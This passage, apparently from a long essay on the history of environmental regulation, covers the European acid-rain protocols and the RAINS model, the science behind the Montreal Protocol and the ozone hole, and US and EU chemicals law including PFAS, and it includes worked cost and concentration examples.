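subject to bⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(Eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ Lⱼ for every area j.

Here Eᵢ is what country i would emit without controls, rᵢ is the amount it removes, and cᵢ(rᵢ) is the cost of removing it. The coefficient aᵢⱼ is the share of country i's emissions that falls on area j, bⱼ is the sulphur that no country's controls can affect, and Lⱼ is the limit for the area. No country can remove more than its technology allows.

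Doubling sulphur emissions roughly doubles the amount of sulphur that falls, so a computer can solve the problem quickly even with hundreds of areas. *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies* (Schopp, Amann and colleagues, 1999) uses a more complicated formula for ozone, because ozone doesn't rise in proportion to the gases that form it.

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. A sensitive lake district receives 40% of A's sulphur and 10% of B's, a total of 50,000 tonnes, but it can tolerate only 20,000. Removing a tonne costs $400 in A, which has done little so far to cut emissions, and $600 in B.

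If both countries cut emissions by the same percentage, each must cut 60%. A pays $24 million and B pays $36 million, a total of $60 million. But keeping a tonne off the lakes costs $400/0.4 = $1,000 in A and $600/0.1 = $6,000 in B. The cheapest solution is for A to remove 75,000 tonnes and B none, at a cost of $30 million. This halves the total but raises A's bill by $6 million, so A has reason to refuse. B could pay A the extra $6 million and still save $30 million compared with equal cuts. In practice, each further tonne costs more to remove and there are many sensitive areas, so the cheapest plan usually requires cuts in more than one country.

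Alcamo and colleagues found a larger saving in the real data. To stop soils in Central Europe from becoming more acidic, every country could cut its emissions by about 70%, at a cost of 52 billion German marks a year. Targeted cuts would do the same for 15.4 billion, and would reduce Europe's total emissions by only 23%.

Their figure of 54 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1980 implies a cost of about 1,400 marks a tonne for the flat cut and about 1,200 for the targeted one. The targeted cut therefore saves money almost entirely by removing fewer tonnes, which assumes that the rest do no harm worth preventing. That assumption was weak, because large health studies around 2000 showed that fine particles, some of which form from sulphur dioxide, were killing many people. Some of the tonnes that the targeted cut left in the air would have been worth removing for health reasons alone.

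### The protocol of 1994

Before negotiators began using RAINS, they had intended to follow the 30% cut with a uniform cut of 60%. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how sample calculations slowly persuaded them to accept unequal cuts. In 1992 they asked IIASA for a range of scenarios. In the scenario they chose as a basis, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30% to 7%. Such shares depend on which pollutants and ecosystems are counted. Schopp and colleagues give 15% for all acid deposition in 1990, but more than half the ecosystems in their total were in Russia. Without Russia, their data give about 26%.

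No affordable plan could bring every area below its critical load, so the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between each area's critical load and the amount falling there in 1990. In the lake district above, this would cut the amount from 50,000 tonnes to 32,000, still above the critical load of 20,000.

The protocol, signed in Oslo, gave each country its own emissions ceiling. Germany had to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, while Greece and Portugal could emit more than they had in 1980. Governments still bargained over the model's results, and Britain won an extra ten years to cut its emissions by 80%.

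Hordijk and Amann attribute the trust in RAINS to IIASA's funding from East and West, its international staff and its openness. Modellers went through the input data with each country, and anyone could check the figures. Both men led the work on RAINS, so their estimate that it saved several billion euros a year should be treated with some caution. The model also had a technical advantage over the world models of the 1970s, because EMEP could test the calculations of where sulphur fell against measurements. Its energy forecasts were much weaker, because those made before 1989 assumed that the communist economies would continue.

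### NAPAP

The United States, by contrast, prepared for its own decision through the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which Congress created in 1980. The program spent more than $500 million on research over ten years. Its surveys found that about 4% of lakes in the sensitive regions were acidic, and that the only clear forest damage was to red spruce at high altitude. In 1987 critics accused its interim report of playing down the harm, partly by counting lakes as damaged only at a very low pH.

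The final integrated assessment of the US National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) appeared only after Congress had passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The law was meant to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from 1980 levels, a figure that had been in draft bills since the early 1980s. NAPAP had produced good science on many separate questions but had put far less effort into telling Congress what different cuts would achieve. Its measurements proved more useful than its conclusions, because the law used its inventory of 1985 emissions to help allocate permits. Grennfelt and colleagues mention that members of Congress had meanwhile travelled to Europe to see damage and experiments.

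Power companies could buy and sell the permits, so cuts were made where they were cheapest, without a central model. But a permit allowed the same emissions wherever the power station stood. In the two-country example, if A could remove at most 90% of its sulphur, trading would remove the same 120,000 tonnes as the equal cuts for $54 million instead of $60 million. Cuts aimed at the lakes would cost only $30 million. The American system was easier to agree on and run, and it removed more sulphur than protecting the lakes required, which turned out to benefit people's lungs.

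### Why the sulphur fell

Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe have fallen by 80% or more since their peak between 1980 and 1990. Most of this fall had causes other than the RAINS model. In Eastern Europe, the large cuts came when communist industry collapsed around 1990. In Western Europe, France had turned to nuclear power, Britain replaced much of its coal with gas, and West Germany had ordered its clean-up before RAINS was ready. In America, the economists Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero found in 1998 that cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal from the West was the main reason emissions had fallen before the permit scheme began.

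The treaties' effect is hard to isolate because participation is voluntary, and the countries that join may be the ones that would have cut emissions anyway, as Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) point out in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*. In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjotta (2003) compared the 1994 emission ceilings with what each country would have done purely in its own interest, and concluded that the protocol was not a major advance.

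Cheap fuel and economic change probably did more than RAINS to reduce sulphur emissions. The model's influence is clearest in governments' decision to abandon equal percentage cuts, which those two factors don't explain. The shared measurements had a more basic effect, because without them countries could have kept denying that their sulphur reached other countries.

Lakes and soils have recovered much more slowly than the air. Decades of acid washed calcium and magnesium out of the soil, and weathering rock replaces them only gradually, so a lake can stay acid after the rain has improved. The RAINS team expected this, projecting that 81% of lakes in southernmost Norway would be acid in 2040, compared with 75% in 1980, even with the best available technology everywhere. *Acidification of inland waters* reports that water chemistry and wildlife are gradually recovering, and that adding lime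 has protected fish in the meantime.

### The convention today

The convention has 51 parties, including the United States and Canada. Its eight protocols also cover nitrogen oxides, heavy metals and long-lasting organic chemicals. For the Gothenburg protocol of 1999, negotiators used a larger version of RAINS to set limits for four pollutants together. Governments amended the protocol in 2012, mainly to protect human health, and added fine particles. The amendment took effect in 2019, and in December 2023 the parties decided to revise the protocol again.

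Ammonia, most of which comes from farming, remains the convention's weak point. By 2019 European emissions had fallen by only 20 to 30%, and North American emissions by even less.

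## The ozone layer, from 1974: a treaty made to be revised

The warning about the ozone layer came from a calculation, eleven years before anyone reported clear damage, whereas acid rain had killed fish in many lakes before governments agreed on limits. Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, and most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms plants. The threat came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had earlier developed leaded petrol, developed CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. By the early 1970s manufacturers were using more of them in spray cans than in refrigeration.

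### How a CFC destroys ozone

In 1971 and 1972 the English scientist James Lovelock measured one of these gases, CFC-11, on a voyage from Britain to Antarctica. He found it everywhere, at around 50 parts per trillion, and thought it harmless. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, noticed that the amount in the air was close to the total that factories had ever made. Almost nothing was removing the gas, so he and his colleague Mario Molina worked out where it would end up and published their answer in 1974.

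Most gases leave the lower atmosphere because rain dissolves them, because sunlight breaks them up, or because they react with hydroxyl, a fragment of water that attacks most compounds containing hydrogen. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, contain no hydrogen, and let through the kinds of sunlight that reach the ground. They therefore last for decades, long enough for the winds to carry them into the stratosphere. Above about 25 kilometres they meet short-wave ultraviolet light, which the ozone below keeps from reaching the ground. This light knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule, and the atom attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

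Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen (O₂). The second uses up a loose oxygen atom (O), which could otherwise have formed new ozone, and frees the chlorine to start again. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the same cycle shortly before, while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle. Chlorine leaves the ozone layer permanently only when it ends up in a compound such as hydrogen chloride that sinks and washes out in rain. The usual estimate is that a chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules on average, which corresponds to a 1 in 100,000 chance of removal per cycle.

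Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If their average lifetime is 100 years, half the gas is still in the air 69 years after emissions stop. Waiting for visible damage before acting would therefore commit the world to decades of further damage.

### Ten years of changing predictions

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if the world went on releasing CFCs at about the rate of the 1970s. Its 1976 estimate was about 7%, with a range of 2 to 20%. The estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

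The swings came from laboratory measurements of individual reactions. Shortly before the 1976 report, Rowland and Molina themselves found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine and keeps it away from ozone, lasts longer than chemists had thought, which roughly halved the predicted loss. In 1977 another group found that a reaction involving nitric oxide was far faster than the textbooks said, which raised the prediction. Later corrections lowered it again. All the central estimates after 1976 fell within that year's range, so the Academy had been fairly honest about its uncertainty. But a politician who followed only the central estimates would have seen the predicted loss double and then nearly disappear.

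The United States acted while the estimates were still changing. Many Americans had already stopped buying spray cans, and some manufacturers had switched to other propellants or to pumps, which often cost less. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community capped its CFC production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30%. World CFC production fell for some years, then rose again because demand grew for refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning.

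DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse, and DuPont stopped looking for substitutes at about the same time. By 1984, the predicted ozone loss was 2 to 4% some time in the next century, and the problem did not seem urgent.

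### The readings from Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, the campaign that also launched Keeling's measurements on Mauna Loa. Its instrument compared two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The less of the first that arrived, the more ozone was overhead. The October average was around 300 Dobson units through the 1960s but had dropped below 200 by 1984.

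Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin took time to check their low readings before publishing them in May 1985. Their instrument was old, so they sent out another, which gave the same results. Another British station, well to the north, showed a smaller fall. The formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, adapted to one reading a year, gives a detection time of about eight years for a loss of 10 units a year and a scatter of 20 units from one October to the next. The delay was therefore reasonable, and the earlier decades of readings supplied the baseline. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had reported low values from Syowa station in 1984, but he had only about a year of data and attracted little notice.

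A NASA satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978. Its software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to a popular story that it discarded them as errors and so hid the hole from scientists. The limit was sensible when NASA set it, since nobody had seen a reading below 220 before 1979. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists the lowest satellite values as 194 units for 1979, 173 for 1982 and 154 for 1983, so the first few years would have raised no flags.

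By the NASA team's later account, they noticed a cluster of flagged readings in mid-1984, while examining the data for October 1983. They compared the readings with those from the ground instrument at the South Pole, which gave about 300 units. Not yet knowing that the ground readings were wrong, they suspected the satellite. By the time the British article appeared, they had worked out that the loss was real and submitted a conference paper, but had not yet presented it. Because they had kept the original data, they could then map the hole over the whole continent and back to 1979.

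### Why no model predicted it

Existing models predicted that most of the ozone loss would occur at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where free oxygen atoms are plentiful. But over Antarctica, ozone was disappearing between about 12 and 20 kilometres, where there are very few. The models included only reactions between gases and left out the thin clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter, when temperatures there fall below about −78 °C.

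In 1986 Susan Solomon, a US government chemist, and her colleagues proposed that these clouds were responsible. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react with each other as gases, but they do react on the surface of cloud particles, releasing chlorine gas. The chlorine builds up during the polar night inside the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that keeps milder air out. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms. Chlorine nitrate had helped to lower the predictions of the 1970s because it seemed to keep chlorine in a harmless form, but it was now part of the explanation for a much larger loss.

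The chlorine also needed a way to keep destroying ozone without loose oxygen atoms. Luisa and Mario Molina supplied one in 1987:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

The cycle begins with a collision between two ClO molecules, so doubling the ClO makes it run four times as fast. This helps explain why the hole deepened much faster than CFCs accumulated. A model that lacked the reaction on the clouds could not have revealed the hole, however much computing power was available. The Academy's range of 2 to 20% did not account for chemistry that nobody had thought of.

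Some scientists thought instead that the winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Others blamed nitrogen oxides that an active sun had created high in the atmosphere around 1980. In August and September 1987, an American-led team tested all three ideas by flying into the vortex from Punta Arenas, Chile, in a DC-8 and a converted spy plane that could reach the depleted layer.

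In late August the planes found about a hundred times the normal amount of ClO inside the vortex, while most of the ozone was still there. By 16 September ozone had fallen steeply wherever ClO was high, and small rises in ClO matched small dips in ozone. Nitrogen oxides were scarce, which ruled out the solar theory, and measurements of long-lived gases showed that the air was sinking, which ruled out the upward-wind theory. The evidence was stronger than a correlation alone because the chlorine rose before the ozone fell, and the known reactions, calculated with the measured amounts, accounted for most of the speed of the loss.

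### The Montreal Protocol

On the day of that flight, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol without having seen the results. In 1985 governments had promised to cooperate on research under a framework, the Vienna Convention, but it set no limits. The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, which contain bromine and were common in fire extinguishers.

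For each gas, a country adds its production and imports, subtracts its exports, and multiplies the result by the gas's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The limit applies to the total for the group of gases. The solvent CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8, so cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-11 counts as much as cutting 125 tonnes of CFC-113. Japan, whose electronics firms relied on CFC-113, could keep more of it by cutting other gases faster.

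The first cuts were far too small to protect the ozone layer. In the late 1980s, the air held roughly 9 million tonnes of CFC-12, which lasts about 100 years on average, so about 90,000 tonnes broke down each year. People were releasing about 450,000 tonnes a year. Emissions would have had to fall by about 80% just to stop the amount in the air from rising. If they had halved and stayed there, the amount would have climbed towards about 22.5 million tonnes, two and a half times the late-1980s level.

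The negotiators had expected to revise the figures and made revision easy. For gases already on the list, parties can adjust the cuts by consensus or, if that fails, by a qualified majority. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without going back to national parliaments. Adding a gas takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. In London in 1990 the parties decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

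Three panels supply the evidence for such decisions, one on the science of the atmosphere, one on the effects on health and ecosystems, and one on technology and costs. The technology panel has five specialist committees, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and includes many engineers from the industries concerned. They may have a stake in the panel's conclusions, but they know whether a hospital inhaler or a fire extinguisher can work without the banned gas. They can also judge how quickly factories can switch, which an atmospheric chemist could not have told the parties in 1990.

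Trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Parties could not buy CFCs from outsiders, and later could not sell to them either, so each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Poorer countries with low consumption received ten extra years to comply. India and China still refused to join without financial help, and in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. If a new refrigerator plant costs $2 million with CFCs and $3 million without them, the fund can pay the difference. Both countries joined soon afterwards.

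The substitutes also caused problems. Many firms first moved to HCFCs, which still do some damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but do warm the climate. The parties added HFCs to the protocol in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which commits countries to cutting them by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Nearly a third of the gases under the protocol are also PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

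### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened without any regulation. Their global model linked the chemistry of the stratosphere to its winds and temperatures, and they let production of the gases grow by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. An ozone hole also appeared over the Arctic. In the 2050s ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed, because the air there had cooled enough for cloud reactions that had previously needed the cold of polar winters. In the northern mid-latitudes, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled in summer.

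In the real world, ozone over the northern mid-latitudes is about 2% below its average for 1964 to 1980, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026). The treaty does not deserve credit for the whole difference between this and the simulation. The simulated growth of 3% a year was modest by the standards of the 1960s, but without a treaty some countries would have acted alone, and the others would hardly have kept expanding production until 2065 as the damage became obvious. The simulation is better evidence about the danger of the gases than about what governments would have done. It included cloud chemistry that was missing from the models of the 1970s, which had predicted a loss of a few per cent.

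### CFC-11 reappears

Countries report their own production, so a dishonest or badly informed government could conceal a breach. Measurements of the air provide an independent check. In round numbers, the atmosphere in the 2010s held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about a fiftieth of it, or 100,000 tonnes, broke up each year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 55,000. Old foam and refrigerators can account for that amount. If the total starts falling by only 33,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to 67,000.

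In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported a rise of about this size since 2012, although countries had declared almost no new production since 2006. The gas might have been breaking down more slowly, or the winds might have changed, so they compared its concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most emissions come from the north and take about a year to mix into the south. The gap between north and south had widened, which pointed to new emissions. They suspected eastern Asia but could not name a country.

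That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used readings from islands off South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 levels jumped whenever the wind came from a source. They traced the winds back, as EMEP had done for sulphur, and found that eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than the year before, and back near their earlier level.

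The episode caused little lasting damage because it ended within a few years. It also exposed a weakness in the network. Nobody could locate the rest of the increase, because few stations are close enough to India, Russia, Africa or South America to detect individual sources there.

### What the treaty misses in 2026

The treaty exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that about 3.6% now escapes and that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The leak is therefore about 19 times what a planner in 2000 would have expected by assuming 0.5% leakage and constant use. At current rates, it could delay the ozone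 layer's recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years.

Parties also disagree about HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in refrigerant factories. Countries report much less of it than scientists find in the air. Air measurements also showed that reports of CFC-11 were incomplete, but the dispute over HFC-23 has lasted for years. It was among the more contentious subjects at the 2025 meeting of the parties, according to IISD.

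WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that the latest complete scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has gone through drafts, outside review in April and a meeting in Geneva in July. A 55-page summary is out, and the full text is due at the end of December. The new assessment also covers proposals to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could affect ozone.

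The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because the polar vortex was unusually strong. In ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. That difference is 10 to 19% of its maximum size of 10.5 million square miles. Recovery is also much slower than the damage was. If ozone over Halley regains 2 units a year instead of losing 10, the time needed to detect the trend rises from eight years to about 24.

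The observing system is nevertheless shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The cuts the Trump administration has sought at NOAA add to the danger, because NOAA's air samples revealed the CFC-11 breach. The oldest ozone series, from Arosa and Davos in Switzerland, reached its hundredth year in 2026, but measurements from two Alpine towns can't detect emissions from a factory in Asia.

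Funding for the treaty is shrinking too. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that in November the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. This is 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years. The technology panel's estimates of the amount needed had started at $1.2 billion, according to UNEP.

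### Science, substitutes or treaty design

The ozone hole probably made delay harder to defend, but it is doubtful that it produced the treaty, as many accounts claim. Its cause was still in dispute when governments signed, and the American chief negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the talks had deliberately left the hole aside. Science had a clearer influence in March 1988. Early that month, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. Within weeks, an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

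DuPont could afford restrictions on CFCs because the gases brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was better placed than most rivals to sell the more expensive substitutes. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's supply. American producers had already supported international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that Congress or the courts would otherwise restrict only American companies.

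The United States also had good reason to act whatever others did. The EPA estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion with the treaty, or $1.4 trillion if it acted alone. The benefits were mostly skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the figures depend heavily on the value placed on a life and on the distant future. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still exceed the cost of acting alone. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in many countries went beyond what the treaty required and mainly reflected national interests, much as Finus and Tjotta later argued about sulphur.

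This argument fits rich countries in the late 1980s well, but it explains less about India and China, which had little to gain from giving up cheap refrigerants early and joined after the fund existed. It also doesn't explain how nearly 200 countries kept tightening their limits for decades. Cheap substitutes and the small number of producers probably explain why the first cuts came quickly. The treaty's design probably explains how the cuts spread to more countries and how the parties later corrected them.

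Petteri Taalas, then head of the WMO, said in 2023 that "ozone action sets a precedent for climate action" (Braun 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*). Climate agreements can also revise their limits as evidence improves, but they mostly lack the ozone treaty's favourable economics, because coal, oil and gas are the main business of the companies that sell them and a large part of the income of several states.

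## Chemicals regulation, from 1976: who must prove harm

The Montreal Protocol controls about a hundred gases. Companies use some 350,000 chemicals, most of them with little or no safety data, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). No government can study so many substances one by one, so it matters a great deal what the law presumes about those nobody has studied. Under Kehoe's rule, leaded petrol stayed on sale until somebody showed harm. In 1976 the United States wrote something close to that rule into law for chemicals already on the market. In 2007 the European Union shifted part of the burden of proof to manufacturers by requiring them to supply the evidence.

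### The American law of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) left about 62,000 existing substances on the market without requiring any tests. The EPA could make a manufacturer test one of them only by issuing a formal rule. To issue one, it had to show that the substance might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed. The agency therefore often needed evidence about a substance before it could require tests, and in three decades it required them for only about 200 substances.

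The maker of a new substance had to give the EPA 90 days' notice and hand over whatever data it had. Most notices contained no test results, so EPA chemists estimated toxicity from similar molecules. The agency obtained restrictions, further tests or a withdrawal for about a tenth of new substances. If it did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start selling.

To ban an existing substance, the EPA had to weigh its risks against its benefits and choose the "least burdensome" remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos and issued it in 1989. Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures. The agency completed no further ban on an existing substance for more than 25 years. Under the original law it restricted only five substances or groups of substances, including CFCs in spray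 cans.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA now ignores cost when it judges whether a risk is unreasonable, but still considers it when choosing a remedy. It can order tests directly, and it must rule on the safety of each new substance before sales begin. In 2024 it banned the last type of asbestos still in use in the country, 35 years after its first attempt.

The reform also requires the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of existing substances under way, each lasting about three years. At that minimum rate, evaluating the roughly 42,000 substances in commerce would take more than 6,000 years. Most don't need a full evaluation, but the EPA has to know which ones do, and manufacturers still don't have to supply a basic set of data on existing substances.

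### No data, no market

Europe once had the same gap. From 1981 it required tests for new substances but not for about 100,000 existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals. The REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) replaced this system in 2007 and applies to both old and new substances. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it.

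The data a company must supply depend on the quantity. At one tonne, basic properties and a few short tests are enough. At 100 tonnes the company normally needs a study in which animals receive the substance for 90 days, and at 1,000 tonnes it may need long-term studies as well. Companies had to register existing substances by deadlines between 2010 and 2018. They have registered more than 20,000 substances, and anyone can look up a summary of the test results.

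REACH changes who must supply data much more than it changes who must prove harm. For about sixty of the most worrying substances, a company must apply for permission and justify each use. For everything else, authorities that want a restriction must still show an unacceptable risk, much as in America. Registration doesn't mean a substance has been found safe, because ECHA checks that every file is complete but examines the contents of only some.

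Companies write these files themselves. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found that about a third of the files it examined for high-volume substances lacked some required data. Most polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, need no registration. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that a third of member states carry out no checks on the restrictions that chemicals law places on PFAS, the group of substances discussed next. Even so, REACH has given European regulators a basic file on most of the chemicals that industry uses in quantity, which their American colleagues lacked for forty years.

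### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) contain carbon-fluorine bonds so strong that many of these chemicals hardly break down in nature. They repel water and grease. The American company 3M began making one of them, PFOA, in 1947, and from 1951 DuPont used it to produce Teflon near Parkersburg, West Virginia. 3M's fabric protector Scotchgard contained related compounds that turn into another PFAS, PFOS. In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist reported that chemicals of this kind enlarged the livers of rats, and advised workers to handle them with great care.

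Evidence that ordinary people had these chemicals in their blood came from outside the industry. Donald Taves, who studied fluoride at the University of Rochester, measured the fluoride in blood samples, burned the samples to ash, and measured again. The ash contained more fluoride than he had found in the blood, so some of the fluorine must have been bound in organic molecules. He and Warren Guy then found such molecules in the blood of people from five cities. The amount did not depend on the fluoride in the local tap water, which suggested another source.

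In 1975 they asked 3M whether the source might be Scotchgard. 3M's notes record that its staff pleaded ignorance, but within months its laboratory had matched the signal to PFOS. The company later found much higher levels in its workers. In a 3M test in 1978, every monkey that received PFOS died within three weeks.

DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA had apparently caused eye defects in unborn rats. It moved women out of jobs that exposed them to PFOA and found that two of seven babies born to its workers had defects of the eye or face, but it did not tell the EPA. Later research did not confirm that PFOA causes birth defects, but DuPont could not have known that at the time. In 1984 its staff found PFOA in tap water they had collected from shops near the plant.

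Small amounts in water matter because people excrete these substances so slowly. At a constant daily intake, the amount in the body eventually levels off at

daily intake × half-life / ln 2

where the half-life is the time the body takes to get rid of half. For PFOA it is about three years, so the body ends up holding about 1,600 days' intake. If a person drinks a litre of water a day and the PFOA spreads through about 13 litres of body fluid, the blood will contain roughly 120 times the concentration in the water.

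In 1997 Kris Hansen, a chemist at 3M, found PFOS in samples from blood banks across the country. She looked for clean blood to compare them with, as Patterson had done for lead, and found it in samples taken from military recruits around the start of the Korean War. 3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population, and in 2000 it announced it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. The company maintains that it published many of its findings and acted responsibly.

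DuPont's files became public because a farmer near the Parkersburg plant, Wilbur Tennant, saw his cattle dying and hired a lawyer. TSCA requires companies to report evidence of a substantial risk, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million for not reporting such evidence. Under a separate settlement, three epidemiologists acceptable to both sides studied about 69,000 people who lived nearby. By 2012 they had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

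Company scientists had therefore done many of the studies that a regulator would have wanted. If REACH had existed in the 1970s, it would have required tests for substances made in such quantities and put summaries of them in a public file. But it would not have revealed that PFOS was in everyone's blood, because it doesn't require companies to test the public. An outsider with an unusual method discovered that, just as James Lovelock had found CFCs over the oceans.

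The US national health survey, which had earlier tracked lead in blood, then measured the effect of 3M's withdrawal. Average PFOS in blood fell from about 30 micrograms per litre in 1999–2000 to about 4 in 2017–2018. With a half-life of five years, the level would have fallen to about 2.5 if all exposure had ended in 2000, so most of the exposure must have stopped within a few years.

### American limits on drinking water

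3M's decision was voluntary, as was the 2006 agreement by eight companies to stop using PFOA by 2015. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a compound that the EPA had reviewed under TSCA. In 2017 people in North Carolina learned that GenX and similar compounds were in their drinking water, downstream of a former DuPont plant. Specialists call this kind of replacement regrettable substitution, and it happens easily when a regulator restricts one molecule at a time.

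In 1991 DuPont's own guideline for PFOA in drinking water was 1,000 parts per trillion. The EPA's advisory levels, which nobody had to obey, were 400 for PFOA in 2009 and 70 for PFOA and PFOS together in 2016. In April 2024 the EPA set the first binding national limits, at 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and at 10 each for GenX and two others, PFHxS and PFNA. A further limit covered mixtures of these three and a fourth substance, PFBS. A water company divides the amount of each by its reference level and adds the results:

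GenX/10 + PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + PFBS/2,000

The total may not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion of GenX and 8 of PFHxS meets both individual limits, but its total is 1.6, so it fails. Water companies had until 2029 to comply, 54 years after Taves and Guy telephoned 3M.

On 18 May 2026 the Trump administration's EPA proposed to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS and rescind those for other PFAS. Water systems could apply for two more years to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, but would have to show compelling reasons and no unreasonable risk to health (National Law Review, *EPA Advances New PFAS Actions*, 2026). The EPA gives a procedural reason for rescinding the other limits. It says that the previous administration decided to regulate those chemicals and proposed the limits in one step, although the law requires a separate round of public comment on the decision.

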